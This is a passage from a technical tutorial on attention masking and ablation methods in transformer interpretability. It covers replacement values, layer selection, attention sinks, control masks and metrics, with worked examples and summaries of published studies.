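Here that is $(1.9 - 2)/0.5 = -0.2$. Keeping the original weights and replacing the source's value with the weighted average of the other values, which is also −0.2, gives the same result. The replacement therefore comes from the rest of the same prompt. The mask has no effect if the source's value equals the average of the others. It can have a large effect even if the source's value is zero, because the remaining weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. That factor is 2 in the example, but 10 for a source with a weight of 0.9.

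**Zero after the softmax.** Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes the source's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. This tests how much that one contribution matters. The weights now add up to 0.5, which never happens in normal operation, so later layers may receive a vector of unusual size.

For a single connection, **zeroing the value** gives the same result as zeroing the attention weight. In practice the two can differ, because every position that attends to a source reads the same value vector. Unless the code makes a separate copy of that vector for the chosen reading position, zeroing it removes the source's contribution to all of them. Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, preferred zeroing the value to removing the token from the layer's input, because removing the token would also change its query and key, and with them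 the attention pattern they wanted to study.

Adding $\log f$ to an attention score, with $f$ between 0 and 1, weakens a connection without cutting it. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which uses such masks to find causal links in time series, points out that this is the same as multiplying the weight by $f$ and then rescaling all the weights to add up to one. With $f = 0.5$, the first weight in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then rises to 0.33 after rescaling. Multiplying without rescaling is a different intervention and would give an output of 0.9.

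Multiplying the score by $f$ has a different effect. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a method for explaining predictions by suppressing tokens' scores, discusses the difference. A score of zero still gives a positive weight, because the exponential of zero is one, and a source with a negative score would gain weight.

A graded change tests how sensitive the output is to the strength of a connection, and it can strengthen a connection as well as weaken it. Xiao and colleagues tried both on audio language models that had failed to recall a background sound from the first turn of a conversation. With Qwen2.5-Omni, they took 80 failed cases at each of three conversation lengths and either boosted attention to the first turn or removed attention to the user's other turns. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. By contrast, copying in the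 last position's vector from a successful run raised accuracy from 13% to 75% in the longest conversations. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the format of the representation and not in where the model attends. However, they edited attention only at the last position and one layer at a time, so their results do not rule out that other positions had failed to pick up the sound earlier.

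**A swapped contribution.** The last two rows of the table replace the source's contribution with another one. Using a dataset mean tests whether the model needs what is specific to this prompt, while using a paired prompt tests whether it needs the difference between the two prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with their negated versions. For each path between groups of tokens, it swapped only the part of the attention output that came along that path. The direct path from the negation word to the last position had little effect. The negation mainly acted first on words such as "the capital of", which then influenced the last position.

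Yoon and colleagues also swapped weights and values separately. The path from "Spain" to the last position mattered mainly because negation changed how much attention "Spain" received, and much less because it changed the information at "Spain". In the example, taking only the weight from the paired prompt gives an output of 0.7, and taking only the value gives 1.4. A mask cannot separate these effects because it removes the weight and value together.

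### The debate over replacement values

Researchers have argued for years about what should replace the activation of an ablated head or layer, and the same arguments apply to a single connection. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) review four common choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with an average over many prompts, and resample ablation with the activation from one other prompt. Noise ablation adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the resulting activations. Zero is an arbitrary choice because a component may not output zero when it has nothing to contribute. Both zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

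Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual states, but they remove only what varies across the dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this explicit by splitting the output of head $h$ at position $t$ into two parts:

$$a_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

Here $\mu_{h,t}$ is the average over a reference dataset and $\delta_{h,t}(x)$ is the deviation on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the numerical example, the value 4 is a mean of 2 plus a deviation of 2, so replacing it with the mean removes only half of its contribution. If every prompt in the dataset is a question about who owns a company, the mean may still encode that the answer should be a company. Testing whether the model uses that information requires a more varied dataset or a different replacement.

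Miller and colleagues demonstrate the consequence in a tiny transformer compiled from source code, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection between components carries only information about position. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, because it is the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary. It appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Earlier work treated the zero-ablation answer as correct and penalized three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. All three methods score perfectly when judged against the resampling answer.

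Miller and colleagues' larger case study is a well-known GPT-2 circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs the John-and-Mary name completion on which Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared removal and restoration. To test such a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong one that survives. The original study used mean ablation of whole components and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated components or connections. Faithfulness was lower with resampling than with the mean, and higher when they ablated connections rather than components. Some combinations exceeded 100%, and others fell below zero, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly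 defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the mechanism for picking the right name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one choice is better than the rest for measuring importance. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. It deletes information that the model needed, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects the importance of the component. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component $A$ with whichever constant does the least damage:

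$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent is used to find the constant $a$ that minimizes the expected loss. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it could take, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

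On the same name-completion task, optimal ablation of the median component in GPT-2 small did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under the older methods came from spoofing. Li and Janson also compared their method with Gaussian noise in causal tracing, where researchers corrupt the subject of a factual prompt and then restore one group of activations to see how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Restoring five neighboring attention layers at the last position recovered up to 42.6% with optimal ablation and 20.2% with noise. For windows centered on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, the averages were 1.7% and 7.0%, respectively. The higher peak is partly a result of the training, because they trained the constant to maximize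 recovery. The lower average for the middle layers is better evidence of a more precise measurement, since the same training should have raised it.

Optimal ablation also leaves some information in place. Its constant is the same for every prompt, so like the mean it can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, and training encourages it to do so. Optimal ablation therefore tests whether the component has to respond to the individual input. The method also depends on the dataset and requires new training for each component or set of components.

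The choice of replacement affects rankings as well as effect sizes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for identifying the components that matter most to a behavior. Several gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced all other components with activations from a paired prompt, but much worse when it replaced them with zeros. A simple safeguard is to repeat the main test with a second replacement. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) did this for attention heads that help a model classify text in several Indonesian languages. It selected the heads using mean ablation, then repeated the tests with zeros, which it treats as a harsher check, and found that the selected heads still mattered. It also warns that a model running on those heads alone can score highly because the zeros removed other heads that had been interfering.

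## Choosing which layers to mask

One position can attend to another in every layer, but the information at each position changes from layer to layer. Depending on which layers it covers, a mask between two positions can therefore prevent a representation from forming, keep its information from reaching another position, or have no effect because the information has already reached it.

### Before, during and after the transfer

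In a hypothetical 24-layer model that completes "Beats Music is owned by", only one route carries the company's identity. In layer 3, attention copies information from "Beats" to the position of "Music". The MLPs of layers 4 to 10 then add facts about the company at that position, including its owner. In layer 12, attention copies the result from "Music" to "by", and the remaining layers turn it into the prediction "Apple".

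| Connection cut | Layers | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Music" reading "Beats" | 1–3 | Wrong | The company's identity never forms |
| "Music" reading "Beats" | 4–24 | Correct | "Music" already holds both words |
| "by" reading "Music" | 1–11 | Correct | "by" does not yet need anything from "Music" |
| "by" reading "Music" | 12 | Wrong | The identity stays at "Music" |
| "by" reading "Music" | 13–24 | Correct | The residual stream at "by" already holds the identity |

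The last row shows how a representation that the model uses can appear unused. In layer 18, a probe could still decode the company's identity at "Music", but cutting "by" off from "Music" there would not change the answer. A researcher with only these two results might wrongly conclude that the answer does not depend on the company's identity. In the first row the answer is wrong, but this does not show which later position needed the identity, or in which layer.

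The reading position also needs information from earlier layers to form its query. Suppose "by" attends to "owned" in layer 6, and the result is used to form the query that picks out the owner in layer 12. Masking "owned" in layer 6 then disrupts the transfer in layer 12, even though "by" can still attend to "Music" there.

Early masks can also remove far more than the information under study. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how late Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, could start combining the numbers in sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. In one test, each token could attend only to itself and the first token during the first 15 layers, and the last position could then read the other tokens for two layers. The model got none of the sums right that it had solved without the mask. In another version, they replaced each token's vector at the end of the first 15 layers with its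 average over many sums that had the same token in that position. On additions of three numbers, the model kept 99.5% of its correct answers. The average contains nothing about the other numbers in the sum, but it does include general context, such as the fact that the text is a sum. The early mask failed because it kept this context from forming, not because the model has to combine the numbers in those layers.

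Early collection and late reading also appear in a study of in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few labeled examples, such as film reviews each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and the model labels a new item. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the label words collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that the last position reads it from them in the late layers. To test the collection step, they stopped the label words in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from attending to any earlier text, either in the first five layers or in the last five.

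Across four classification datasets, masking the first five layers changed the models' outputs most. Masking the last five layers or random other words had a negligible effect, and masking more of the deep layers made no difference. For one news story, GPT-2 XL's five most likely next tokens were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the first five layers masked, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". None of the four possible labels was in the top five anymore, although "World" still scored highest among them.

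Wang and colleagues relied on a correlation for the reading step. In the deep layers, the last position's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice of label with an AUC-ROC near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second experiment offers some causal support. They discarded everything from the examples except the stored vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:", and GPT-J still chose its original label 89% of the time. With random words in place of the label words, the figure was 49%, or 71% for the best of 20 random sets. The label words therefore hold most of what GPT-J needs, but this experiment does not show in which layers the last position reads them. A direct test would block the last position from attending to the label words in one range of deep layers at a time.

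### One layer, several layers or all of them

The number of layers to mask at once depends on how the model spreads the transfer across layers. Three versions of the invented model illustrate this. In the single version, attention moves information from "Music" to "by" only in layer 12. In the redundant version, it moves the same information in layers 11, 12 and 13, and any one of them is enough. In the split version, it moves a different part of the information in each of those layers, and all three are needed.

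| Layers in which "by" cannot read "Music" | Single | Redundant | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 11–13 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1–11 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 1–12 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 12–24 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 13–24 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| All 24 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Masking a single layer locates an effect most precisely, but a null result means little, as the redundant version shows. In Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, single-layer masks did have clear effects. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to every token except the first, one layer at a time, and left the rest of the model intact. Counting layers from zero, masking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and masking layer 16 did so on all but two. Masking layer 13 also mattered for sums of the form A − B − C. Yet the stripped-down model,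 in which no position receives information about the other numbers until layer 15, kept more than 98% of the full model's correct answers on those sums. The intact model therefore relies on something in layer 13 that the task does not require. The study does not explain this reliance.

An all-layer mask tests whether the direct connection matters at all. It cannot show which layers transfer the information, and it is more likely than narrower masks to cause incidental damage. It is mainly useful as a reference point for those narrower masks. If it has no effect, there is little reason to search for a critical layer.

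Cumulative masks extend either from a chosen layer to the top or from the bottom to a chosen layer. Masking to the top shows by which layer the model has finished reading from other positions. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, applied a stronger version of this test to three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B, setting the whole attention output to zero at every position. The model kept about 0% of its correct answers when attention was removed from layers 17 to 32, but at least 99.9% when it was removed from layers 18 to 32. Layer 17 is therefore the last layer where attention is needed. Yan numbers layers from one, so this is the layer that Mamidanna and colleagues call 16. Some passages of Yan's paper put the boundary one layer earlier. Because numbering conventions differ, a report of a mask should specify which one it uses.

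Masking from the bottom shows how late the reading can happen. Combining the two directions can separate redundant transfer from split transfer. In the redundant version, masking either layers 1–12 or layers 12–24 is harmless, because each mask leaves one of the three layers open. In the split version, even masking only layers 1–11 or layers 13–24 is harmful. A real model may fall between these cases, with some layers contributing more than others.

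Most studies use a sliding window, a fixed number of neighboring layers that the researcher masks together and then shifts through the model. The width of the window affects the width of the resulting dip in performance. Suppose the transfer occupies $t$ consecutive layers and the window covers $k$ layers and moves one layer at a time. If the model needs every one of the $t$ layers, any overlap does damage, and the number of harmful windows is

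$$k + t - 1$$

If any one layer is enough, a window has to cover all $t$ of them, and the number is

$$k - t + 1$$

or zero when $k$ is smaller than $t$. For a transfer over three layers and a window of nine, these formulas give 11 and 7. A transfer in a single layer would produce nine harmful windows, so a broad dip does not by itself show that the model reads over many layers. (All three counts assume that the transfer is not too close to the first or last layer.)

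A researcher also cannot replace a test of a window of layers with the sum of single-layer results. Two studies show this for activation patching. One of them, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the peak effect of patching several layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the peak of the summed single-layer effects, and that windows could make weak localization look more pronounced.

 

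In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patching GPT-2 XL one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, which grew sharper as wider windows of layers were patched together. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches windows of two and four layers in vision-language models and warns that a large joint effect does not mean every layer in the window does the same work.

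In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared all-layer masks, single-layer masks and windows of three, five and seven layers in robot-control models. They call a pathway distributed if masking all layers severely harms performance but masking any local window has only a mild effect. They treat a narrow window with a large effect as a candidate bottleneck. In π0.5, preventing the action tokens from attending to the image in all layers cut success on a set of long tasks from 93.5% to zero. Masking only a window around the most vulnerable layer cut it to 4%, which suggests a bottleneck. In another model, OpenVLA, local masks on the text reduced success to zero at several depths.

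"Distributed" transfer can be either redundant or split. OpenVLA's result resembles split transfer, because separate local masks each destroyed performance, and redundant transfer would have survived them.

### The factual recall experiment

Geva and colleagues used sliding windows in the 2023 experiment that introduced Attention Knockout. They drew factual queries from the CounterFact dataset and, for each model, kept a random sample that it answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They separated the subject of each query ("Beats Music") from the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"). They blocked the last position from attending to the subject positions, to the other earlier positions, or to itself. Each mask covered every head in a window of layers centered on one layer. The window was nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a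 fifth of each model's depth.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the original answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions lowered it by 35% to 45%. These are relative changes, so a 60% fall would reduce a probability from 0.8 to 0.32. Part of the fall comes from masking the first position of the prompt, whatever word is there.

In both models, the peak for the relation came in earlier layers than the peak for the subject. This order also held for queries in which the subject came later in the sentence, so word order alone does not explain it. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first takes in the relation and then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject. The order of the peaks fits this account but does not prove that the second step depends on the first.

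A follow-up experiment in GPT-2 XL located the subject information more precisely by blocking the last position from attending to all the subject tokens except one. The probability of the prediction typically fell by 50% to 100% when the final subject token was blocked, but the prediction was usually preserved when only that token was left unblocked. This is expected, because of the subject tokens, only the final one can attend to the whole name.

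They also repeated the main experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The two peaks appeared in the same order throughout, except that in GPT-2 XL, masking the relation tokens in any single layer had no significant effect. A researcher who tried only single layers could have concluded that the last position does not read the relation directly.

Geva and colleagues suggest that several layers process the relation. Either redundant transfer or many small contributions that add up would produce this result. Wider windows cut more connections and, as expected, produced larger falls, so a larger fall with 21 layers is not in itself stronger evidence than a smaller fall with five.

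### Other models and other tasks

The layer ranges from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do not automatically apply to newer models, which differ, among other things, in how they build a representation of the subject. To study this process, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the final subject token into its 50 most likely vocabulary tokens and measured the share related to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of early MLPs over ten consecutive layers lowered this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

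In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a study of 17 models, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a wider range of models. They removed the MLP or attention output of five consecutive layers at the final subject token. Early MLPs mattered most in the majority of GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention mattered more in most Qwen models. However, LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model derived from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

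This study examines how a model builds the subject representation, by removing whole outputs rather than single connections. It does not show when the last position reads the subject. It suggests that masking attention among the subject's own tokens in the first layers could do more harm in a Qwen model than in GPT-2, so those layers may not be safe to mask.

The timing of the transfer also varies between models. Mamidanna and colleagues found that in two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, the transfer stage had to begin earlier and last longer than in Llama-3-8B. The best stages they found began after nine layers and lasted seven or eight layers, but kept only 62% to 65% of the correct answers on two-number additions.

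In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries and altered the vectors of all positions before the current one. Freezing those vectors, so that later layers kept reading an old version, did little harm if it began at about layer 15 or later. Replacing them with noise did little harm only if it began at about layers 20 to 25 or later. Between these points, the earlier positions needed no further processing, but the current position still had to read them.

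Replacing the vector for "Italy" in the question with the vector for "France" made the models answer "Paris" if the swap came in an early enough layer. If it came in roughly the top third of the layers, they still answered "Rome".

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then skipped attention entirely from a chosen layer upward. For some combinations of model and task, skipping it in about the top 30% of layers barely reduced performance. Skipping attention hurt Mistral-7B much more when it answered questions about a passage. On single-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell to chance level in every case they tried. They suggested that arithmetic might require attention through the top layer because every token is critical.

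This is not a general property of arithmetic, since later results show that Llama-3-8B can add three-digit numbers without any attention in its last 15 layers. The studies used different models and prompts, so it is still unclear why Llemma failed. Masking experiments should therefore test the upper layers of the specific model they use. If skipping all attention above some layer doesn't hurt performance, masking one connection there will probably have no effect, even if the model used the information in an earlier layer.

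### A procedure for finding the range

The following steps assume that the researcher has already chosen the connection and the performance metric.

1. Divide the data into two parts that differ in content, such as topic or wording. Set the second part aside.
2. On the first part, train a probe at the source position in every layer and note where the variable becomes decodable. This suggests where reading could begin, but a failed probe in earlier layers does not rule them out.
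3. Mask the connection in all layers, then sweep a window across the whole model. A window of about a sixth of the depth is a reasonable start, shifted by no more than half its width.
4. Repeat the sweep with single layers and with a wider window. Add cumulative masks in both directions if the results suggest redundant or split transfer.
5. Write down the chosen range and the expected effect, then run that mask once on the second part of the data. Include the neighboring windows for comparison.

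The second part of the data matters because a sweep tries many windows and the researcher picks the best. Even if no window had a real effect, one would look best by chance.

Khan and colleagues followed most of this procedure with their 28-layer model, which chooses between named options. They moved each option's name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description. A lower rate after masking means the mask stopped the option's marker token from using the name. They chose the layers on 160 department and topic questions and confirmed them on 160 hardware-failure and sentiment questions. Layers are numbered from zero.

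| Layers in which the marker cannot read the name | Name followed, selection questions | Name followed, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 12–15 | 48.1% | 65.0% |
| 14–17 | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| 16–19 | 11.2% | 18.8% |
| 18–21 | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| All 28 | 5.6% | 1.9% |

The same two windows stand out in both halves, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Masking single layers narrowed the location further. Over all 320 questions, masking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 51 for masking layers 14 to 17 together.

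The probe results would have been a poor guide for choosing which layers to mask, because a probe could already decode the name at the marker in layer 0, long before the layers where masking mattered. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the critical reading would happen in the first third of the network, and a sweep of only those layers would have missed it.

Activation patching gave a second estimate of the layer at which the marker stops reading the name tokens. The researchers copied the marker's vector from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. Before layer 13, this restored less than 5% of the correct option's lost advantage, because the marker still read the swapped name in later layers. At layer 16, it restored 90% on the selection questions and 70% on the held-out ones. Copying the name tokens' vectors instead worked well up to layer 15 but had no effect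 by layer 24, when the marker no longer depended on those tokens.

Khan and colleagues repeated the sweep on four related versions of the model, and the best window was always layers 14 to 17 or 16 to 19. All five models come from the same trained network. A separately trained model needs its own sweep, because even a change of random seed can move the transfer to a different layer.

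## When performance falls: ruling out damage done by the mask

Khan and colleagues' model mostly stopped following misplaced option names when a mask kept its marker tokens from attending to them in layers 14 to 17. This suggests that the model needs the information the markers get from the names, but a mask can also lower a score when the model doesn't need the representation being tested. The mask may block access to an attention sink, increase the attention weights on other tokens, push activations outside their normal range, or block unrelated information held at the same position.

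### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a large share of attention although they carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT the sinks are often the markers that separate sentences, and in image models they are patches of background. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight goes to a sink.

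Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and two other tokens 0.05 each, and that their values are 0, 2 and 4. The head's output is

$$0.90 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.3$$

Masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.5, ten times what they were, and the output rises to 3. The head was almost inactive on this input, but with the mask it adds a strong signal that the rest of the model would not normally receive. Masking the second token instead would multiply the remaining weights by only 1.05 and change the output to 0.21.

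Setting the first token's weight to zero after the softmax would leave this output at 0.3. A researcher who suspects a sink can therefore run both versions. If the fall in performance disappears when the other weights stay as they were, rescaling probably caused it. The comparison does not always come out this way, because rescaling can also reduce the disturbance to a head's output, as *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) points out.

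The damage can be severe. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when a model caches only the most recent keys and values, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out. Keeping just four initial tokens brings it back down. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) disrupted attention in models that had to recall a list. Disrupting the first token harmed recall of the whole list, while disrupting any other position harmed recall only nearby. The models do need their connection to the first token, but this is no evidence that they use a representation stored there.

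### The first position in factual recall

Geva and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking the last position from attending to the first usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whichever word came first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) suggests why the word matters so little. It traces the sink to a learned bias in the queries and to how the first layer's MLP and the key matrix process the positional encoding.

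In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so masking it also blocks attention to the sink at the first position. When the relation comes first, masking the relation blocks attention to the sink instead. On those queries, masking the relation did indeed hurt performance more, and over a wider range of layers.

Geva and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the first position always readable. Blocking the subject now reduced performance by up to 40%, compared with up to 60% before. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 had reduced performance by about 20% throughout, but now reduced it by less than 5%. The effects of blocking the subject and the relation still peaked clearly in different layers, so the main conclusion still held, but the original effect sizes were too large.

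The new figures may be slightly too small, because leaving the first position open lets the last position read the first token of any subject that begins the prompt. If that subject is a single token, the mask blocks nothing. This should matter little for most subjects, since their final token carries most of the information. Another result suggests that the first position did not itself hold the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output at the last position pointed to the predicted answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, but for none when the last position could attend only to the first.

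Leaving the first token readable is a sensible default. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to everything except the first token and the current one, to keep the model working in a reasonable range. This default is less safe in vision-language models, where *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the attention sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If so, leaving the sink readable can let that information get around the mask. Reporting results with the first token both readable and blocked, as Geva and colleagues did, covers either possibility.

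### Activations outside their normal range

A model's later layers learned to process the vectors that occur in ordinary runs, but an intervention can produce vectors that never occur in those runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all vectors for one class of input lie within distance 1 of a center, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1) relative to it. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the normal range, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

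Their proof concerns patching, and none of the three methods they tested on real networks was attention masking. But a mask can create a similar mismatch, because the masked heads add altered vectors to the residual stream while other components add their usual ones. Khan and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their own study.

Such a shift does not always matter. Grant and colleagues call a change $v$ harmless if the later computation $\psi$ ignores it, so that

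$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$$

for every relevant activation $x$. They call a change pernicious if it activates pathways that are dormant in normal use. The model may then behave as the hypothesis predicts, but through a mechanism that it never uses on ordinary inputs. For a masking study, this would mean a fall in performance that looks like confirmation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network no ground truth shows which interventions succeed for the right reason. How far the activations moved cannot settle the question alone, since a large shift may be harmless. Researchers therefore rely mostly on control masks, which should disturb the model about as much as the main mask without touching the connection that the hypothesis is about.

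### Control masks

The simplest control cuts an equal number of randomly chosen connections, from the same reading positions and in the same layers. The bracket-matching study examined later uses such a control. But cutting the same number of connections does not guarantee an equal disturbance. In the three-token example, cutting one connection multiplies the other weights by 10, while cutting another multiplies them by 1.05. Random draws mostly pick connections with small weights, so a better control draws many times from connections with weights similar to those the main mask cuts.

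Another control blocks attention between tokens that play the same role in the prompt but are irrelevant to the answer. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used it to study how models link a cultural item to an identity. One of their questions asks whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter, equally experienced, for a talk on Feng Shui. The third option is that either could be chosen. Floro and Benedetto scored each prompt by

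$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

They wrote 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items. One prompt in each pair includes the identity associated with the item, and the other has an unrelated identity instead. Binding strength is the average difference in $S$ between the two prompts, ignoring its sign. It measures how much the associated identity increases the model's tendency to choose a person.

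They then blocked the tokens of the associated identity from attending to the item in two or three heads per model. Binding strength fell in all eight models, by 9% to 23.5%. As a control, they blocked the other identity in the prompt from attending to the same item in the same heads. This raised binding strength by 5% to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. If blocking any identity from attending to the item in these heads did damage, the control should have lowered binding strength too.

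The control may still disrupt the model too little. Floro and Benedetto selected the heads because their attention from identity to item helped distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The associated identity therefore probably attends to the item more than the other identity does, so blocking it removes more attention.

They also applied the main mask to randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with 100 draws for each instruction-tuned model. The average change stayed within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads. This addresses a worry about circularity, since they selected and tested the heads on the same distinction. But most random heads may pay little attention to the item even without the mask.

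*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) addresses this with two random controls. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it compares selected sets of 100 heads with random sets from the same layers, and with random sets that also match the selected heads in how much they attend to the image. One selected set beat every attention-matched draw but not every draw matched by layer alone. Running both controls is worthwhile because the attention-matched one, which looks stricter, was easier to beat.

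Matching on attention has limits, because a head's attention weight may be a poor guide to its effect. For each of the 448 heads in their encoder, Khan and colleagues measured the attention from markers to their own option's name, and how far the misplaced name's lead shrank when they replaced the head's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11. The head with the most attention to the name, at 74.8%, was not among the twenty with the largest effects, and the head with the second-largest effect had almost no attention to the name.

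Replacing a head's whole output also removes whatever else the head does, so some of this mismatch is expected. The correlation was 0.73 across 13 four-layer windows, where the effect came from masking the connection to the name itself. Those windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent measurements.

The remaining control, which keeps the mask and changes the task, is the most direct test of whether the mask has blocked unrelated information. Floro and Benedetto found that with their mask in place, the instruction-tuned models chose the associated identity less often on cultural questions, by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points. On neutral questions, such as one about cryptocurrency trading, the share of equal-treatment answers rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the mask had not made the models worse at answering questions in general.

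The result was different on a related task, where the question was only which identity is most associated with an item. There, the same mask weakened the effect of the associated identity by 5% to 31%. The selected heads thus help to retrieve the association as well as to act on it, a broader role than the first result alone suggested.

### An encoder study with several controls

Khan and colleagues used several of these controls on one model. Six of their masks blocked other kinds of connection, such as those from the marker to the question or to the text being classified. None of the six changed the rate of following a misplaced name by more than 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window, whereas the main mask lowered it by 50.7 points in layers 14 to 17.

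The controls did not all remove the same amount of attention as the main mask. Averaged over all heads and layers, 24.9% of the markers' attention went to the question, 17.3% to the text and 5.4% to their own option's name. Masking the question or the text therefore removed more attention than the main mask but lowered performance far less, which makes the comparison with these two controls more convincing than if the sizes had matched.

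Their strongest evidence comes from applying one mask to three versions of the same 951 questions. The first version has the correct names, the second moves the names onto the wrong descriptions, and the third has the correct names but no descriptions.

| Layers in which the marker cannot read the name | Correct names: accuracy | Misplaced names: name followed | No descriptions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
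| None | 86.4% | 58.8% | 83.8% |
| 14–17 | 86.5% | 14.5% | 61.5% |
| 12–19 | 87.0% | 12.8% | 46.9% |
| All 28 | 86.3% | 7.3% | 12.7% |

If the masks had damaged the model generally, accuracy would have fallen in the first column, where the model can still rely on the descriptions, but it did not. In the last column, where the names are the only evidence about the options, the same masks greatly reduce accuracy. On the misplaced-name questions that Khan and colleagues had held out when choosing the layers, the mask on layers 14 to 17 also raised the share of answers that matched the correct description from 23.1% to 77.5%. A damaged model might stop following the name, but it would be unlikely to start choosing the right description instead.

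Their experiments on whole heads provide an example of this damage. Substituting averages for the outputs of the 80 heads with the largest effects lowered the rate of following the name on the held-out questions from 75.0% to 29.4%. This was the intended effect, but accuracy with correct names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%, whereas doing the same to 80 random heads lowered it only to 85.2%. The 80 heads with the largest effects evidently do much more than read names.

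### Choosing a metric

Whether a mask appears to do harm also depends on the performance measure. In the invented example below, a mask changes the probabilities that two models assign to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. Accuracy here means giving the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
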